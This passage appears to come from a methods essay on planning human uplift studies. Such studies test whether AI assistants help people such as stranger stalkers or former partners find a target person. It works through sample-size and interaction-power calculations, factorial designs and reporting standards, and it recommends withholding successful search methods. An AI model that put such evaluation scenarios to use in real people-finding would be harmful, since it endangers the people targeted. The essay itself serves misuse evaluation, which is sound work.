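The number of people needed in each arm to detect a difference between two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means accepting a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is as large as assumed. For success rates of 40% and 60%,

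*n* = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.24) / 0.04 = 94.1,

so one profile needs about 95 people per arm, or 190 altogether.

Comparing two profiles requires more people. The quantity of interest is now a difference between two differences, and chance affects all four success rates behind it. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, gives the variance of such a comparison as the sum of each cell's variance divided by its size. If *D* is the difference in uplift, the number of people per cell is

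*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the four cells] / *D*².

Suppose AI raises success from 40% to 60% for one profile and leaves it at 40% for the other. Then *D* is 20 points and *n* = 7.84 × 0.96 / 0.04 = 188, or about 190 participants in each of four cells. The total is about 760, four times as many as a study of one profile would need.

| Question | People per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|
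| Does AI add 20 points for one profile? | 95 | 190 |
| Does uplift differ by 20 points between two profiles? | 190 | 760 |
| The same, if the sample is 80% one profile and 20% the other | Unequal | About 1,190 |
| Does uplift differ by 10 points, as in the weighting example? | About 640 | About 2,500 |

A representative sample is a poor way to compare groups, as the third row shows. *Utilising high-dimensional data in randomised clinical trials* (2023) shows that if a share *r* of participants has one of the profiles, the total sample must be 1 / (*r*(1 − *r*)) times the size needed for a single comparison, which is 4 times for an even split and 6.25 times for an 80:20 split.

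Differences between groups are also often smaller than the overall effect, which quickly increases the sample size needed. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) describes this problem. Such a difference has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so estimating it as precisely requires four times as many people. If the difference is also half as large as the effect, researchers need four times as many again, or 16 times in total. The figure in the last row of the table is slightly lower, about 13 times, because so few strangers in that example succeed without AI that their results vary less.

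This is easy to overlook when planning a trial. The plan for a fertility trial, *Gonadotropin therapy in idiopathic hypogonadal non-obstructive azoospermia (APHRODITE Groups 3–4)*, uses the first formula to calculate that it needs 860 participants to detect a rise from 40% to 50%. It then says that the same 860 would be enough to detect a 10-point difference in effect between two groups of patients. By the second formula, the trial would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting that difference.

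The crossed design uses the same participants to study both knowledge and skill. With 95 people in each of eight cells, or 760 in total, it can detect a 20-point uplift in any one profile. Combining the skilled and unskilled searchers gives 190 people for each of the four rates needed to compare high with low knowledge. Regrouping the same 760 people by skill allows a comparison of high with low skill.

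The eight-cell design can't reliably show whether knowledge matters more for unskilled searchers than for skilled ones. Estimating that difference involves all eight cells, and *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) quotes a calculation by Byar that such an estimate has 16 times the variance of a main effect. With 95 people per cell, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference only if it were about 40 points.

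Even a sample of 760 would be large. The median in the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed was 110, and only three of the 16 had more than 1,000 participants. If each person spent an hour on tests and two hours searching, a study of 760 would need 2,280 hours of supervised sessions. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a 0.5% significance level for new claims about AI, which would raise the sample for the crossed design to about 1,280. The guidelines are new, though, and nobody has yet checked whether following them improves studies.

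If each person searched for two invented targets, one with AI and one without, a study of a single profile could use 95 people instead of 190. The order of the two searches has to be random. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, one group planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second, but no group revised without it, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra day. Even with random order, someone who uses AI in the first search may copy its methods in the second.

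*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* treats such studies as mainly descriptive, so the usual rules about statistical power apply less strictly, although a larger study will still capture more of how people and AI work together. Watching 40 people could show how someone with a partner's knowledge uses an assistant, but it could not establish whether AI helps that person more than it helps a stranger unless the difference were very large.

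### When to add another profile

Access is worth adding as a factor when a login could help with the task, such as when participants must learn where the target is this afternoon. Crossing access with every other factor would double the study to 16 cells and 1,520 people. Few strangers have a login to their target's account, so researchers could give a dummy tablet only to extra participants with Mark's profile. This would require two more cells and 190 more people, and would show whether AI helps someone use access he already has.

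Acquaintances are worth including because they are the largest group of stalkers in the American surveys. AI may also raise scores more for someone who knows a moderate amount about the victim than for a stranger or a former partner, and a study of only those two groups would miss this. Adding them would take a third fact sheet containing what a colleague would know. Giving it to participants at both skill levels would add four cells and 380 people.

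Recently separated partners should probably be the standard high-knowledge profile, since most of what they know about the target is still correct and the danger to the target is often greatest soon after separation. An extra profile could represent a man who separated five years ago and has half his facts out of date, but researchers need it only if they want to know how quickly a former partner's advantage fades.

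A team that can recruit only 190 people should study one profile rather than split the sample. The recently separated, unskilled partner without a login is a reasonable choice if harm is the main concern. The team should first have about 20 people try the task without AI. If 18 of 20 succeed, the true success rate without AI plausibly lies between 68% and 99%, which may leave no room for a 20-point gain. The team could then measure how long the task takes instead of whether people succeed, or study stranger stalkers.

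### What to report

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for reporting automated tests of AI models. An appendix gives provisional advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. Under this advice, researchers should report which features they wanted in their sample, how they defined terms like "novice", how they recruited participants, and what the study was too small to show.

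For a people-finding study, a useful report would include:

- each profile's definition, its scores on the tests before the task, and the number of people in each arm;
- success with and without AI for each profile, along with the uplift, its plausible range and the time taken;
- the difference in uplift between profiles, with its own plausible range;
- which comparisons the researchers planned in advance;
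- the exact model, any extra tools, and the AI training participants received;
- whether safeguards were on, how often each profile met a refusal, and whether participants could switch assistants;
- AI use in the control arm, and any harm to participants or targets;
- false identifications, by profile and arm;
- any weights used to calculate an average.

A report should list the difference between profiles separately because readers often infer it wrongly. Suppose AI adds 22 points for stranger stalkers, with a plausible range of 2 to 42, and 16 points for intimate-partner abusers, with a range of −4 to 36. The difference is just 6 points, with a range of −22 to 34. A careless report might still say that AI helps the stalkers but not the abusers, because only the stalkers' range excludes zero. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this mistake among the likely reasons so many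 studies claim to have found differences between groups. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a survey of 50 medical trial reports, of which 35 analysed subgroups, but only 42% of those 35 tested whether the effects differed.

False identifications need separate figures because a success rate can hide them. Imagine these results for 100 strangers in each arm:

| Final answer | Control arm | AI arm |
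|---|---|---|
| Right person | 30 | 50 |
| Wrong person | 10 | 40 |
| No answer | 60 | 10 |

The uplift is 20 points, but AI also led 30 more searchers to the wrong person. If the searchers acted on their answers, AI would have put more bystanders than targets at risk. Former partners might make fewer such mistakes than strangers, and a figure combining the two groups would hide that difference.

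Some details, such as successful search methods, would be dangerous to publish. STREAM recommends that sensitive material covered by its own criteria be left out of the public report and given to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, with a statement from that body included in the report. The same arrangement would let outsiders check a people-finding study without making its search methods public.
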